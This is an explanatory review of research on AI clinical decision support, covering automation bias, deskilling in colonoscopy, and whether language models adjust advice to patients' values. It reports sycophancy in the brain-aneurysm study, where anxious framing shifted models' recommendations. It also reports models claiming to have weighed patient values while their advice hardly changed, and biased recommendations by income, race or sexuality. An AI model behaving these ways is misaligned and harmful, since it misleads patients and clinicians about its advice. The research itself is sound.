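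Developers acknowledge that their models lack some relevant facts about patients. *Personalising intravenous to oral antibiotic switch decision making* describes a model that estimates when patients can switch from antibiotics given through a drip to tablets. Its outputs suggest that, based on clinical measurements alone, almost all patients could be suitable for the switch by the fourth day of treatment. The paper adds that some patients will have risk factors that the model does not take into account.

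Citations may make the problem worse for these patients. If the software recommends a drug for Helen and cites the guideline's rule for people with her blood pressure and risk, the passage will support the advice for the patient described in her record, so her doctor could check it and find nothing wrong. In the CORA study, physicians were most likely to give up a right answer when the evidence for a wrong one looked good.

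An example with partly invented numbers shows how this could affect a clinic's results. Suppose 900 of 1,000 patients resemble the CORA questions, and doctors gain and lose right answers at the rates in the study. The advice then produces about 114 more right decisions for these 900 patients. For the other 100, a fact outside the record makes the advice wrong, and doctors working alone would make the right decision for 50. If the advice leads doctors to give up 35.4% of those 50 right decisions, about 18 patients get a worse plan. The clinic still gains about 96 right decisions overall. Under these assumptions, the total number of right decisions would fall only if more than about 42% of patients were exceptions like these.

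The main danger for patients with unusual needs is therefore that they do worse while the average improves. A hospital that checked only its overall accuracy would miss this, because the system would be working well for most of its patients.

The harm could also be smaller than in this example, because a doctor can give up a right answer only if she had one. In the 2010 study by Weiner's team, doctors without AI made an error-free plan in only 22% of the visits where a life circumstance mattered. A doctor who never asks about Helen's nights would prescribe the standard drug with or without the software. The software could even help if it prompted her to ask. The written tests provide little evidence about whether it tends to prompt such questions or discourage them.

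### Decisions with several reasonable answers

The right treatment often depends on facts about the patient beyond the diagnosis. *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks*, the 2025 trial by Goh and colleagues with 92 doctors, gives the example of a two-centimetre lump found by chance in a hospital patient's lung. An immediate biopsy may be best for someone who is unlikely to come back, and repeated scans for someone with a short life expectancy.

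The trial used five cases based on real patients and revealed the information in stages, so doctors had to commit to answers before learning more. Half of the doctors could use GPT-4 as well as their usual references. They scored 43.0% on average, against 35.7% for those with the usual references alone, and spent about two minutes longer on each case. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) explain in *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*, an earlier report of the same trial, that the scores look low because the marking scheme gave points for every reasonable answer the experts could think of, so 40% is not a failing mark.

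The doctors with GPT-4 scored 6.2 percentage points higher on questions that depended on the details of the case, which is the best evidence here that a language model can support individual care. They also showed empathy for patients and colleagues more often in difficult situations. The researchers suspect that the model encourages this because people rated considerate answers highly during its training. The doctors with GPT-4 also spent more time, which may have helped, but most of their advantage remained after the researchers adjusted for it.

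However, the marking scheme gave no penalty for wrong answers. A doctor who planned the right test, then added a harmful drug after reading GPT-4's suggestions, would lose no points for the drug and might gain some for other additions. Longer answers also scored higher, and adjusting for length reduced the difference between the groups from 6.5 points to 3.7. Reviewers also rated potential harm separately and found little difference. They judged that 4.2% of answers written with GPT-4 had a high likelihood of causing harm, compared with 2.9% of the others, and that 8.5% had a medium likelihood, compared with 11.4%. The trial therefore shows that doctors took up useful suggestions, but not how often they replaced a good plan with a bad one.

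A British experiment on antibiotics did include wrong advice. In *The impact of artificial intelligence-driven decision support on uncertain antimicrobial prescribing*, Bolton, Wilson and colleagues (2025) asked 42 clinicians from 23 hospitals to decide, in 12 cases, whether a patient receiving antibiotics through a drip should switch to tablets. This gave 504 decisions. Clinicians always had the patient's data and a national decision aid. In some cases they also saw recommendations from an AI model and from a system that applied the guideline.

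In a study of antibiotic prescribing, clinicians often kept their original decision when the AI's recommendation was wrong, and most cases had similar results with or without the software. CAMO-Net's *How AI decision support influences antibiotic prescribing*, a summary from the research network behind the study, concludes that the finding challenges concerns about over-reliance and automation bias.

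That conclusion is too strong, because across all 504 decisions clinicians were less likely to switch a patient from a drip to tablets when they had the software. The clearest change came in a case where the AI and the guideline system both advised against switching. Most clinicians without the software switched this patient, and most with it did not. The researchers counted not switching as the right answer because the patient's real doctors had kept the drip, but those doctors may have been too cautious. *Optimising antibiotic switching via forecasting of patient physiology* reports that 19% of patients in England remain on a drip although they meet the criteria for tablets. Clinicians in the experiment resisted some wrong advice, but with the software they shifted towards keeping patients on a drip, which hospitals already tend to do for too long.

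Half of the participants disagreed that the AI had changed their decisions, so a hospital that asks its doctors whether software influences them may get a misleading answer. The participants opened the AI's explanations in only 9% of the cases where they could. Physicians in the CORA study made mistakes even though they had to read and rate the evidence, which they might not open in ordinary work.

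### Alerts that clinicians ignore

The usual worry about older rule-based alerts is that clinicians rely on them too little. Kouri and colleagues estimated that clinicians used decision-support systems about a third of the times they could have. Alert fatigue is one likely reason, since doctors who have learned to dismiss needless warnings quickly will do the same with important ones.

According to *Intelligent Reasoning Cues* (Sivaraman, Mason and colleagues, 2026), clinicians often report that systems for predicting sepsis or sudden decline flag patients who are irrelevant or whom they are already watching. These predictions have helped patients only modestly, largely because they don't consistently change what clinicians do.

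Ignoring alerts can be a reasonable habit. Suppose an alert appears 100 times a week, is useful five times, and takes a minute to check properly. A doctor who checks every one spends an hour and 40 minutes to find five useful warnings. A doctor who closes them all is right 95 times but misses five problems, one of which could be serious. The same habit would be much more harmful with a system like CORA, which was right in 87.5% of decisions.

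The share of alerts that doctors override is hard to interpret by itself. A high share could mean that doctors are careless, that the alerts are poor, or that many patients are exceptions. To tell these apart, someone has to review a sample of the overridden alerts and judge whether each was right for the patient, using information from outside the record where it matters.

Prompts sometimes work. *The effectiveness of intravenous (IV) to oral (PO) antibiotic switch (IVOS) interventions*, a review of ways to encourage the same switch as in the British experiment, describes an American system that prompted doctors when they ordered certain drugs by drip. The average dose given by drip fell by 11.1%, and the average dose by mouth rose by 3.7%. The review also found that rates of response to alerts and acceptance of recommendations varied substantially between studies. A prompt that names an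 available alternative while the doctor is choosing a treatment probably has a better chance of changing her decision than a general warning about a patient she already knows is ill.

### What intensive care doctors wanted from AI

Sivaraman and colleagues also studied how doctors think while using advice. They observed and interviewed six intensive care teams, then asked 25 doctors in advanced training to think aloud while deciding how to treat four complicated sepsis cases. Each doctor used a different AI display for each of three cases and none for the other.

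Doctors distinguished between decisions that follow a protocol and decisions left to their judgement. When sepsis is first suspected, they start fluids and antibiotics quickly because delay is dangerous. For such guideline-driven decisions, they wanted the AI only to confirm what they were doing. They were more interested in help with complicated patients, for example in deciding when to withdraw several treatments from someone who is slowly improving, but doubted that the AI could take everything relevant into account. One doctor from a neurological unit pointed out that protecting a patient's brain can matter more than meeting the blood pressure target in the sepsis protocol.

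Software that only confirms guideline-driven decisions will rarely lead a doctor to abandon a right answer. It also can't correct her when she is wrong, and its agreement may make her overconfident. If a patient is an exception to the guideline, the doctor's habit and the software's advice could both be wrong, as the physicians and CORA were in 44 decisions. The doctor would then have less reason to ask another question.

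The sessions showed that AI can influence a doctor's decision without convincing the doctor that it is right. For a patient called Richard, every display mentioned diuretics, drugs that remove excess fluid. Twelve of the 19 doctors who saw a display considered giving them, and nine did. One of the six doctors without AI considered them. In four other instances, doctors dropped a plan after seeing that few clinicians had chosen it for similar patients. This may protect patients from a doctor's eccentric choices, but it could also discourage doctors from choosing an uncommon plan that suits an unusual patient.

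Another display prompted closer thought. It flagged an old heart valve problem in a patient whose latest scan showed no valve disease. Four of the five doctors who saw this looked for further evidence, decided that her heart could cope with more fluid, and were willing to give it. None of the six doctors without AI gave her more than a litre. Here the display pointed out something unusual without making a recommendation, so the doctors had to explain it themselves.

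Nobody knows which of these decisions were best for Richard or Deborah, so we can't tell from the study how often doctors relied on the advice too much or too little. The study also had only five or six doctors for each combination of case and display, which is too few for firm comparisons. It does show that doctors can respond to advice in ways other than accepting or rejecting it.

### An experiment that would settle the question

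Chanda and colleagues propose experiments that pair both right and wrong answers with cited passages that support them, contradict them or merely concern the same topic, or with no passages at all. This would show whether doctors give up right answers because the AI's advice appears to be supported. Qazi's group has already tested a remedy in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a warning display that raised scores by 7.6 percentage points.

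Neither kind of experiment tests clinicians on patients whose records lack the decisive facts. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (2026) notes that most randomised studies have used fixed written cases or structured tasks. A written case contains whatever its author thought relevant, so the doctor doesn't have to notice a hint, ask about it and decide whether the answer matters more than the AI's advice.

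Weiner's method of sending actors to appointments could fill this gap. The guideline's advice would be correct for each actor's medical record, but in half of the visits the actor would hint at a circumstance that made it wrong. The researchers would randomly switch the decision support on or off for each visit. No real patient would receive deliberately wrong advice.

The important comparison is how often doctors make a suitable plan for patients who are exceptions, with and without the software. If they do so in 22% of these visits without it, as in Weiner's earlier study, detecting a fall to 12% would take roughly 220 visits in each group, and more if each doctor saw several actors. Recordings would show whether the doctors had stopped asking about the hints or had asked and then followed the software anyway. Visits with ordinary patients would show how much the software helped them.

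## Do clinicians lose skill when they work with these systems?

Experiments with wrong advice show what clinicians do while using the software, whereas deskilling concerns how well they work without it, for example when the system is down or when they have to judge its advice themselves. Deskilling could take three separate forms. Experienced clinicians may lose a skill they have stopped practising. Trainees may never acquire it, because the software did the work while they were learning. Clinicians may also learn the software's mistakes and keep making them without it.

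Many clinicians worry about losing skills. In a 2026 survey reported in Wolters Kluwer's *Clinicians and patients are calling for greater oversight in healthcare AI use*, 77% of doctors and 70% of nurses were concerned about deskilling from over-reliance on AI. Fierce Healthcare's *Wolters Kluwer Health survey examines AI use and concerns among clinicians, patients* gives the sample as 355 clinicians. Wolters Kluwer sells UpToDate, a reference work that clinicians use to check answers, so it benefits if they distrust general AI tools. But EMARKETER's *81% of doctors report AI use, but ‘deskilling’ is a top concern* also reports that 88% of doctors were at least mildly apprehensive about losing skills, and that 70% were very or somewhat concerned about today's students and residents. These figures measure worry and can't show whether anyone has lost a skill. In the Wolters Kluwer survey, 73%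 of clinicians were somewhat or very confident that they could tell whether an AI's answer was clinically valid without consulting another source.

### The Polish colonoscopy study

In a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. A common measure of the doctor's performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. Higher rates are associated with better prevention of bowel cancer. AI software can mark suspected growths on the screen as the camera moves.

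Four Polish centres introduced such software in late 2021 as part of a trial. It switched on or off automatically depending on the date, so the same doctors used it on some days and not on others. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the software was introduced with those done without it in the three months after, 1,443 in total. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and averaged almost 28 years' experience.

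Before the AI software arrived, the doctors found an adenoma in 226 of 795 colonoscopy patients (28.4%). Afterwards, on days without AI, they found one in 145 of 648 (22.4%), a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The rate of advanced adenomas, which are the most likely to become cancer, stayed at about six per 100 colonoscopies. The doctors may therefore have missed mostly less dangerous growths, although advanced adenomas were too rare for a firm conclusion.

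The study shows that detection fell after the software arrived, but not that the software caused the fall. The researchers had no similar centres without AI for comparison, so they couldn't tell what the doctors would have found in the same months if they had never used the software. Something else that changed that winter could have caused the fall.

Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the centres used the free capacity to see patients from their waiting lists. The number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second, of which 734 used AI. Doctors with more patients to see may look less carefully, and the researchers had no data on how long each inspection took. However, the count covers only diagnostic colonoscopies, and the doctors had stopped screening, so their total workload may have risen less than the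 count did. Patients from the waiting lists may also have been less likely to have adenomas.

Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for patients' age and sex, and the odds of finding an adenoma were still 31% lower after the software arrived. But they could not fully adjust for the reason for the colonoscopy, which was missing for 37% of patients. Chance may also have exaggerated the fall at some centres. The largest fall, 12.1 percentage points, was at the centre that had started with the highest rate, 39.7%. A centre with an unusually high rate in one three-month period will often have a lower rate in the next by chance.

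On days with AI, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, which is more than on days without AI but less than before the software arrived. The doctors may have become worse, and the software may have made up for only part of the loss. If so, randomised trials may overstate the benefit of AI, as Budzyń and colleagues suggest, because doctors in the comparison group would also have lost skill by using it. Alternatively, patients in the second period may have had fewer adenomas to find, which would lower the rates both with and without AI.

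Even if the software did cause the fall, the doctors may have kept their skill but made less effort. A doctor used to having the software mark growths might search less actively without it. In an interview published by The Hospitalist, Budzyń and Romańczyk first described the result as "a genuine change in behavior". They were more cautious in December 2025 in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, their reply to several letters about the study, including one by van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025). They wrote that they had designed the study to generate hypotheses, and that trials must now determine whether the effect is genuine.

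### The Norwegian study

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors at three Norwegian clinics through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked first without AI, then with it, then without it again. Yuichi Mori was an author of both studies.

| | Poland | Norway |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 19 experienced | 6 experienced, 7 inexperienced |
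| When they worked without AI again | On some dates, while still using AI on others | After the AI had gone |
| What counted as a detection | An adenoma or cancer | A polyp of at least 5 mm |
| Detection before AI | 28.4% | 29.7% |
| Detection without AI, after using it | 22.4% | 30.0% |

Among the experienced Norwegian doctors, detection was 28.3% before AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% after it. None of these differences was statistically significant, but a meaningful loss is still possible. The confidence interval for the change after AI is compatible with detection anywhere between about 23% and about 31%, and it overlaps with the interval from Poland.

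The two studies also measured different things. The Norwegian study counted polyps (any growths on the bowel lining) only if doctors judged them by eye to be at least five millimetres across. If the Polish doctors missed mainly small adenomas, this measure would not detect the same loss. Timing could matter too. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that deskilling may disappear once the AI is removed, which would also fit the idea that doctors make less effort while they are used to having it.

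The Norwegian study wasn't randomised either. All the doctors went through the phases in the same order, so any improvement with practice could have hidden a loss of skill. For the inexperienced doctors, the last phase came on average 17 months after the first.

A few months may be too short to show how skills fade. *Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) describes a group of accountants who had used a non-AI automated system for more than ten years. When their firm took it away, they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks.

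### Trainees who learn with the software

The seven inexperienced doctors in Norway had done between 100 and 1,000 colonoscopies before the study. They found a polyp of at least five millimetres in 31.9% of patients before using AI, 39.5% while using it and 36.3% afterwards. Once the researchers took into account which doctor did each procedure, the odds of finding such a polyp were about the same after AI as before it, although they had expected the improvement to last. The software helped these doctors while it was on, but they apparently learned little from it. Three of the seven did 25 or fewer procedures in the last phase, so the study could have missed a modest lasting benefit.

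To find out whether AI prevents trainees from acquiring a skill, researchers would have to compare trainees who use it with similar trainees who don't. Lenharo reports that the AI company Anthropic ran a randomised trial of this kind with software engineers. All 52 engineers could search the web during a coding task, and half were also prompted to use an AI assistant. In a quiz on what they had learned, the AI group averaged 50% and the others 67%. The AI group did especially badly on questions about finding errors in code, the skill they would need to check an assistant's work. The trial covered a single task and hadn't yet been peer reviewed.

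Clinicians can also learn from using the software. In the Nairobi study of primary care visits, clinicians triggered fewer alerts over time, possibly because they were learning from earlier ones. What a trainee learns probably depends on whether she has to form her own view before seeing the software's answer.

### Learning the software's mistakes

A trainee who reads a wrong explanation and can't recognise the error may remember it as fact. In *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration*, Teng, Tan and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 111 medical students to receive correct AI explanations, misleading ones or none while answering 25 multiple-choice questions. The misleading explanations, which often drew a false conclusion from accurate facts, significantly lowered the students' accuracy, and the correct ones didn't significantly improve it. The students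 weren't reliably more confident in their right answers than in their wrong ones.

The students hadn't yet begun their main hospital placements, and the questions were very hard for them. According to EndoAI (2026), those without explanations got 21% right, barely above the 20% expected from guessing if each question had five options. The trial shows that misleading explanations can harm beginners' answers. Because the students given explanations could still see them while being tested, it doesn't show that they remembered the mistakes or became worse at diagnosis.

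Other experiments test people after the AI is removed, though in much simpler tasks. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition*, 175 university students imagined they were clinicians and classified tissue samples for an invented disease by whether dark or light cells were more common. Participants could pick up the AI's bias, and warning them that it made errors reduced this effect. Whether doctors do the same with real patients is unknown.

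People who learn from an AI don't always pick up its faults. In *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026), 300 novices estimated the probability that a white blood cell was cancerous, first with feedback on the right answers, then with an AI, and finally alone. A person is well calibrated if, for example, about 70% of the cells they rate at 70% turn out to be cancerous. The researchers paid a bonus based on the Brier score, the squared difference between the estimate and the truth, which penalises confident errors most heavily. The AI was 94% accurate, but in one version its probabilities were often too cautious. Practice with this version improved people's calibration, perhaps because its caution offset their overconfidence.

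### From lesions to life circumstances

The best data on deskilling concern finding growths on a screen. A doctor repeats this task many times a day, the software does much of the searching, and a laboratory can check what she removes. The software doesn't help the doctor find out that Helen gets up several times a night to look after her husband, so the doctor wouldn't lose that skill in the same way. But she might lose the habit of asking if the advice on her screen regularly seemed complete without such details.

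A loss of this kind would also be harder to notice, because hospitals can count adenomas but their records don't show the questions a doctor failed to ask. Doctors may also have less of this skill to lose, since those in Weiner's 2010 study often missed such circumstances without any software.

Budzyń and colleagues agreed with one of the letters that deskilling might be worse for flat growths called sessile serrated lesions, because finding them takes more mental effort. If so, complex reasoning might decline more than we would expect from the colonoscopy figures, but nobody has tested this. At most, the Polish study is a reason not to assume that long experience protects a skill. We can't use it to predict how many fewer questions, if any, Helen's doctor would ask after a year with the software.

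### Can some skills safely lapse?

Doctors have given up skills before without obvious harm. Nabil Chehade, a surgeon quoted by Tanner, remembers worrying that colleagues trained in keyhole and robotic surgery wouldn't know how to open the abdomen when something went wrong. He says that 15 to 20 years later they don't need to, because newer techniques can deal with many of those complications. Van de Sande's group describes "skill reallocation", in which a doctor practises one task less because a reliable tool does it, and has more attention for others. For example, a doctor who no longer has to search every frame for growths could take more care to inspect the whole bowel.

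A short calculation shows when losing an unaided skill would outweigh the tool's benefit. Let *G* be the gain in detection when the tool is on, *L* the loss when it is off, both compared with doctors who have never used it, and *w* the share of procedures done without it. The average change is (1 − *w*) × *G* − *w* × *L*. Detection therefore gets worse overall when:

***w* > *G* / (*G* + *L*)**

Budzyń and colleagues cite an analysis of 20 randomised trials in which AI raised detection by 8.1 points. If that gain and the Polish fall of 6.0 points are both accurate, the tool could be off for up to 57% of procedures before overall detection fell below its pre-AI level. But if the doctors in the trials' comparison groups had already lost six points, the real gain would be 2.1 points and the limit would be 26%.

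This calculation covers only the times when the tool is off, but doctors also need skill when it is on and wrong. In the CORA study, physicians who kept a correct answer against the system's advice could do so only because they had first worked it out themselves. Van de Sande and colleagues accept this point, writing that reallocation becomes unsafe if institutions fail to preserve the abilities people need when automation is absent, degraded or misleading.

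The surgical example doesn't answer this objection, because in that case new techniques also took over the rescue. If Helen's doctor stops asking about her nights and the software has no field for them, nothing else in the appointment will provide that information. A hospital could reasonably let doctors forget how to calculate a risk score by hand but still require them to be able to take a history and explain why a recommendation doesn't fit the patient.

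### Withdrawing the tool at random

Budzyń and colleagues call for randomised crossover trials, in which doctors work with and without AI in random order. These trials would separate the effect of the software from the effects of seasons and waiting lists. But if a loss of skill lasts, doctors who start with AI will carry it into their period without AI, so the trial would also need a group that has never used the tool.

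A more informative trial could randomly assign half of a group of clinics to use decision support for a year while the others wait. The researchers would then switch the software off and send in actors playing patients with complicated problems, such as two illnesses whose treatments conflict or a job that makes the usual plan unworkable. Recordings would show whether doctors in the clinics that had used the software asked fewer questions or made worse plans than doctors in the other clinics. Trainees would need a separate comparison because they start with different skills from doctors who have practised for 20 years.

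After the test, the researchers could randomly return the software to half of the clinics that had used it, then test all the doctors again without it three months later. If only the doctors who had stayed without the software recovered their skill, the loss would be real but reversible. Some of the test cases should be of a kind that the software is known to get wrong. If doctors who had used it made the software's mistakes more often than doctors who never had, they would have learned those mistakes from it.

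## Does the advice change when the patient's wishes and circumstances change?

A language model can read a sentence about Helen's nights and might change its advice, which a fixed-rule alert about her blood pressure can't do. Researchers can test whether the advice changes by giving a model the same case several times and varying only what the patient wants or how she lives. Yu and colleagues ran a similar test when they asked GPT-4 about the short 14-year-old boy, but they varied whose side the model took, and they used a single case.

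Good advice should change when the patient has a relevant reason for a different plan, but not when only an irrelevant detail changes. Patients like Joan, who have good reason to decline a drug, are poorly served by a model that gives everyone the guideline recommendation. But the model shouldn't simply agree with everyone either, because that doesn't help a frightened patient who is about to make a mistake.

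### Thirteen versions of the same patient

In *The Value Sensitivity Gap*, Basu (2026) tested four language models on two cases drawn from notes about patients on Medicaid, the American public insurance programme for people with low incomes. One patient was having chemotherapy and had no primary care doctor. The other had chest discomfort, anxiety and a substance use disorder.

Basu wrote 13 versions of each case that differed only in the final sentence. One version said the patient had stated no preference. The other 12 gave two opposite wishes on each of six topics: involvement in the decision, quality or length of life, risk, the burden of treatment, cost, and natural remedies. Each model answered each version once, for a total of 104 trials. In each trial, the model made a recommendation and scored how aggressive it was, from 1 (most conservative) to 5.

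The default orientation is the model's average score when the patient states no preference. To measure the size of a shift, Basu compared the score for a stated preference, *A*, with the score for no preference, *A*₀, and divided the difference by four, the largest change the scale allows:

**shift = |*A* − *A*₀| / 4**

For eight of the 12 preferences, Basu decided beforehand whether the score should rise or fall, then counted how many moved that way.

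| Model | Default score | Average shift in points | Share of possible shift | Moved in the expected direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 3.5 | 0.6 | 16% | 6 of 8 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 2.0 | 0.7 | 18% | 6 of 8 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2.0 | 0.5 | 13% | 5 of 8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.0 | 1.1 | 27% | 8 of 8 |

In every usable trial with a stated preference, the model reported that it had acknowledged the patient's values. This is weak evidence, because the instructions told the models to integrate stated preferences explicitly into their reasoning. The scores moved by 0.5 to 1.1 points on average, or 13% to 27% of the possible shift. Basu's text also gives 3% to 7%, which doesn't fit the formula and matches what we get by dividing the score change by four twice.

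Basu concludes that a model's statement that it has considered the patient's values may hide advice that has hardly changed. That may be right, but these averages probably understate how responsive the models were, because four of the 12 preferences gave no reason to expect a more or less aggressive plan. In one of these four, which is close to Helen's situation, the patient needs a simple plan because of work and caring duties. Claude's and Gemini's scores didn't change at all for this patient, but a simpler plan can be just as aggressive, so the score can't show whether the models took the request into account.

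The scale also limits some shifts, since a model that starts at 2 can fall by only one point for a patient who wants gentler treatment. Every time Claude or Gemini missed a preference, its score had stayed the same, and a recommendation that was already conservative may have suited some of those patients. When the patient wanted to live as long as possible or was willing to take risks, both models' scores rose by an average of two points.

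The models' default recommendations differed from one another by more than most patients' wishes changed them. For the patient with chest discomfort and no stated preference, GPT-5.2 scored its recommendation 4, while Claude and Gemini both scored theirs 2. If these scores mean the same thing across models, a hospital's choice of model could affect the advice more than the patient's wishes do. But each model scored its own recommendations, and one may rate a plan as aggressive when another would rate it as moderate.

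No clinician checked whether the plans differed as much as the scores, or whether a larger shift would have been better. It might not be, since someone with chest discomfort may need urgent tests even if they prefer natural remedies. The experiment can't support a ranking of the four models because it used only two cases and one run of each version.

### Changing the instructions

Basu also tried six ways of making GPT-5.2 more responsive, using only the patient with chest discomfort.

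| What the researcher added | Share of possible shift | Moved in the expected direction |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 17% | 4 of 8 |
| List the patient's values before recommending | 15% | 4 of 8 |
| Score each treatment on several criteria | 23% | 5 of 8 |
| Explain what would change if the patient had opposite values | 23% | 4 of 8 |
| Examples of how values should change advice | 23% | 4 of 8 |
| A second step that reviews the advice as an ethics auditor | 17% | 4 of 8 |
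| Report the model's own default leanings first | 23% | 5 of 8 |

None of the differences was statistically significant, and the best results amount to one more preference out of eight. The ethics auditor couldn't have improved the model's advice, because the experiment recorded its comments but never gave them to the model. The examples stated that patients who put quality of life first should get less aggressive care, yet they didn't raise the number of shifts in the expected direction. Basu suggests that developers may have to change the training instead, but one case is too little evidence to rule out that better instructions could work.

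### Frightened patients

A larger study, *The Influence of Patient Persona and Affective Framing on Management Recommendations* (Narayan, Mariajoseph and colleagues, 2026), used the real cases of 67 patients with an unruptured brain aneurysm, a bulge in an artery that may burst. Treatment can also cause serious harm, so specialists often advise monitoring. The patients' specialist team had recommended monitoring for 49 and treatment for 18.

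The researchers wrote four versions of each case: a clinician's description, the same facts in the patient's voice, and two in which the patient was also anxious, either about having treatment or about leaving the aneurysm alone. Three models answered each version five times, 4,020 runs in total, and they used the majority answer.

In each comparison between two versions, the model kept the same recommendation in 78% to 97% of the cases where it gave a definite answer to both. But some recommendations changed when only the voice did. Gemini withdrew a recommendation to treat in seven cases and never added one. Gemini also switched from clipping (open surgery) to coiling (done through a blood vessel) in six cases, and ChatGPT did so in seven. Neither switched from coiling to clipping. The patient's medical facts and wishes were the same in both versions, so nothing justified these changes.

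The patient's anxiety affected each model differently. When the patient feared treatment, Claude switched in ten cases from recommending it to giving no firm answer. When the patient feared leaving the aneurysm alone, 85% of Gemini's answers opened with empathy, but it recommended treatment for 20 patients, compared with 21 when the patient expressed no fear. As in Basu's experiment, a sympathetic answer did not mean that the advice had changed.

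Where anxiety did change a definite recommendation, the new recommendation matched the specialist team's decision in 10 cases and differed from it in 18. Narayan and colleagues count the 18 as harmful. They suspect sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell people what they seem to want to hear.

Some of these shifts could also be good individual care. A patient who lies awake fearing that an aneurysm will burst may reasonably accept more risk to be rid of it. The team's decision can't show which shifts were justified, because it stayed the same whichever fear the researchers added. The researchers invented the fears, and nobody asked the real patients what they wanted. Missing facts may also explain some disagreements. *Inter-Model Variability of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude in Treatment Recommendations* studied the same three models and the same condition, but its written cases left out patients'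 other illnesses and blood-thinning drugs, which the specialists would have known about.

### One answer where doctors disagree

Chandak, Alkin and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?*, kept each patient's wishes fixed and looked at how much the advice varied. They wrote 50 dilemmas with two medically reasonable options, such as holding a psychiatric patient in hospital against their will or letting them go home. Twenty-five physicians chose once in each case, and 12 language models chose ten times.

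In 24 of the 50 cases, neither option received more than 70% of the physicians' votes. The typical model gave the same answer at least nine times out of ten in 82% of the cases, and its answers varied no more where physicians were divided. The models often mentioned values that favoured each option, then chose the same option again.

This is partly good news for defenders of consistent advice, because it eases the worry that language models are less consistent than Meehl's formulas. But when doctors are evenly split, a patient who consults several of them may learn that she has a real choice. If she instead asks the same model several times, she will probably get the same answer and may think it is the only sensible one. Chandak and colleagues also estimated how much weight each model gave to values such as respecting the patient's wishes and avoiding harm. Most models fell within the range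 of the 25 physicians. Even so, a popular model's leanings could affect millions of patients, far more than any one doctor treats.

### Labels in place of reasons

Advice can also change for reasons unrelated to what the patient needs or wants. According to Mount Sinai's *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?* (2025), Mahmud Omar and colleagues gave nine language models 1,000 emergency department cases, each with 32 different patient backgrounds and identical clinical details. Across more than 1.7 million recommendations, the models occasionally changed their advice with the patient's background. They recommended advanced scans such as CT or MRI more often for high-income patients, and no further testing more often for low-income patients.

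A 2026 review, *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*, also reports that the models more often directed patients described as Black, homeless or LGBTQIA+ towards urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health assessment. They recommended mental health assessments six to seven times as often for some LGBTQIA+ groups as for others. Neither clinical reasoning nor guidelines supported these differences. Chinese models can show bias too. *Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care*, a study of three such models, found that one, Qwen, suggested less need for pain medication in women.

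A low income doesn't show that a particular patient can't afford a scan or would rather go without it. Some poor patients may be unable to pay, but that doesn't justify the income difference in the models' advice. Advice based on that assumption repeats the mistake of a doctor who decides that a poor woman won't keep taking her pills. In Basu's experiment, a patient's request for a cheaper option changed the score by only a quarter of a point on average. The two studies used different cases and measures, so we can't say that models respond more to an income label than to a request. Testing both in the same cases would be easy and would show which changes the advice more.

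### Liver cancer and the patient's condition

The experiments so far used written cases, but in *Evaluating the clinical utility of large language models for hepatocellular carcinoma treatment*, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2026) used the records of 13,614 Korean patients treated for liver cancer between 2008 and 2020. They gave ChatGPT 4o, Gemini 2.0 and Claude 3.5 each patient's recorded facts and the guidelines, and asked for the single best treatment. The models' choices matched the actual treatment for only 27% to 33% of patients.

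The researchers then compared survival between patients whose treatment matched the advice and patients whose treatment didn't. They used the hazard ratio, which here is the death rate of the matched patients divided by that of the others. A ratio below 1 means the matched patients died at a lower rate.

| Model | Early cancer | Intermediate cancer | Advanced cancer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT 4o | 0.74 | 1.01 | 1.65 |
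| Gemini 2.0 | 0.90 | 1.15 | 1.59 |
| Claude 3.5 | 0.85 | 1.06 | 1.48 |

No patient received treatment because of a model's advice, and the patients whose treatment differed from that advice were different from the other patients from the start. The results therefore don't establish that the models give good advice in simple cases and dangerous advice in complicated ones.

The cancer's stage best predicted both the doctors' choices and the models'. After stage, the doctors' choices depended more on blood tests of liver function, while the models' choices depended more on the size, number and spread of the tumours. The models also had information about liver function, but it affected their advice less.

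In early liver cancer, ChatGPT often recommended surgery where doctors had destroyed the tumour with heat or blocked its blood supply. Patients whose treatment differed from its advice were older and had worse liver function than those whose treatment matched it. In advanced cancer, the patients whose treatment differed had better liver function, and the cancer had spread beyond the liver in 24% of them, compared with 62% of those whose treatment matched. Doctors often treated the tumour directly in patients with better liver function and less spread, although the guidelines recommended drugs that act on the whole body.

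These differences alone could produce the pattern in the table. Suppose that treatment doesn't affect survival, and that 70% of patients with strong livers and 40% of those with weak livers survive for five years. In early cancer, a model recommends surgery for everyone, and doctors operate only on patients with strong livers. The matched patients then have 70% survival and the others 40%, so the advice looks excellent. In advanced cancer, the model recommends a drug for everyone, and doctors give it only to patients with weak livers. The matched patients then have 40% survival and the others 70%, so the advice looks harmful.

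This problem is called confounding. Yang and colleagues adjusted for the differences they could measure, and the pattern remained. With one method, the hazard ratio for patients whose treatment matched ChatGPT's recommendation was 0.85 in early cancer and 1.51 in advanced cancer. But the registry didn't record the tumour's exact position, the patient's frailty or the patient's wishes. Within each treatment, patients whose treatment matched the recommendation didn't consistently live longer than the average for everyone who had that treatment, which also suggests that agreement with the model was not what helped them.

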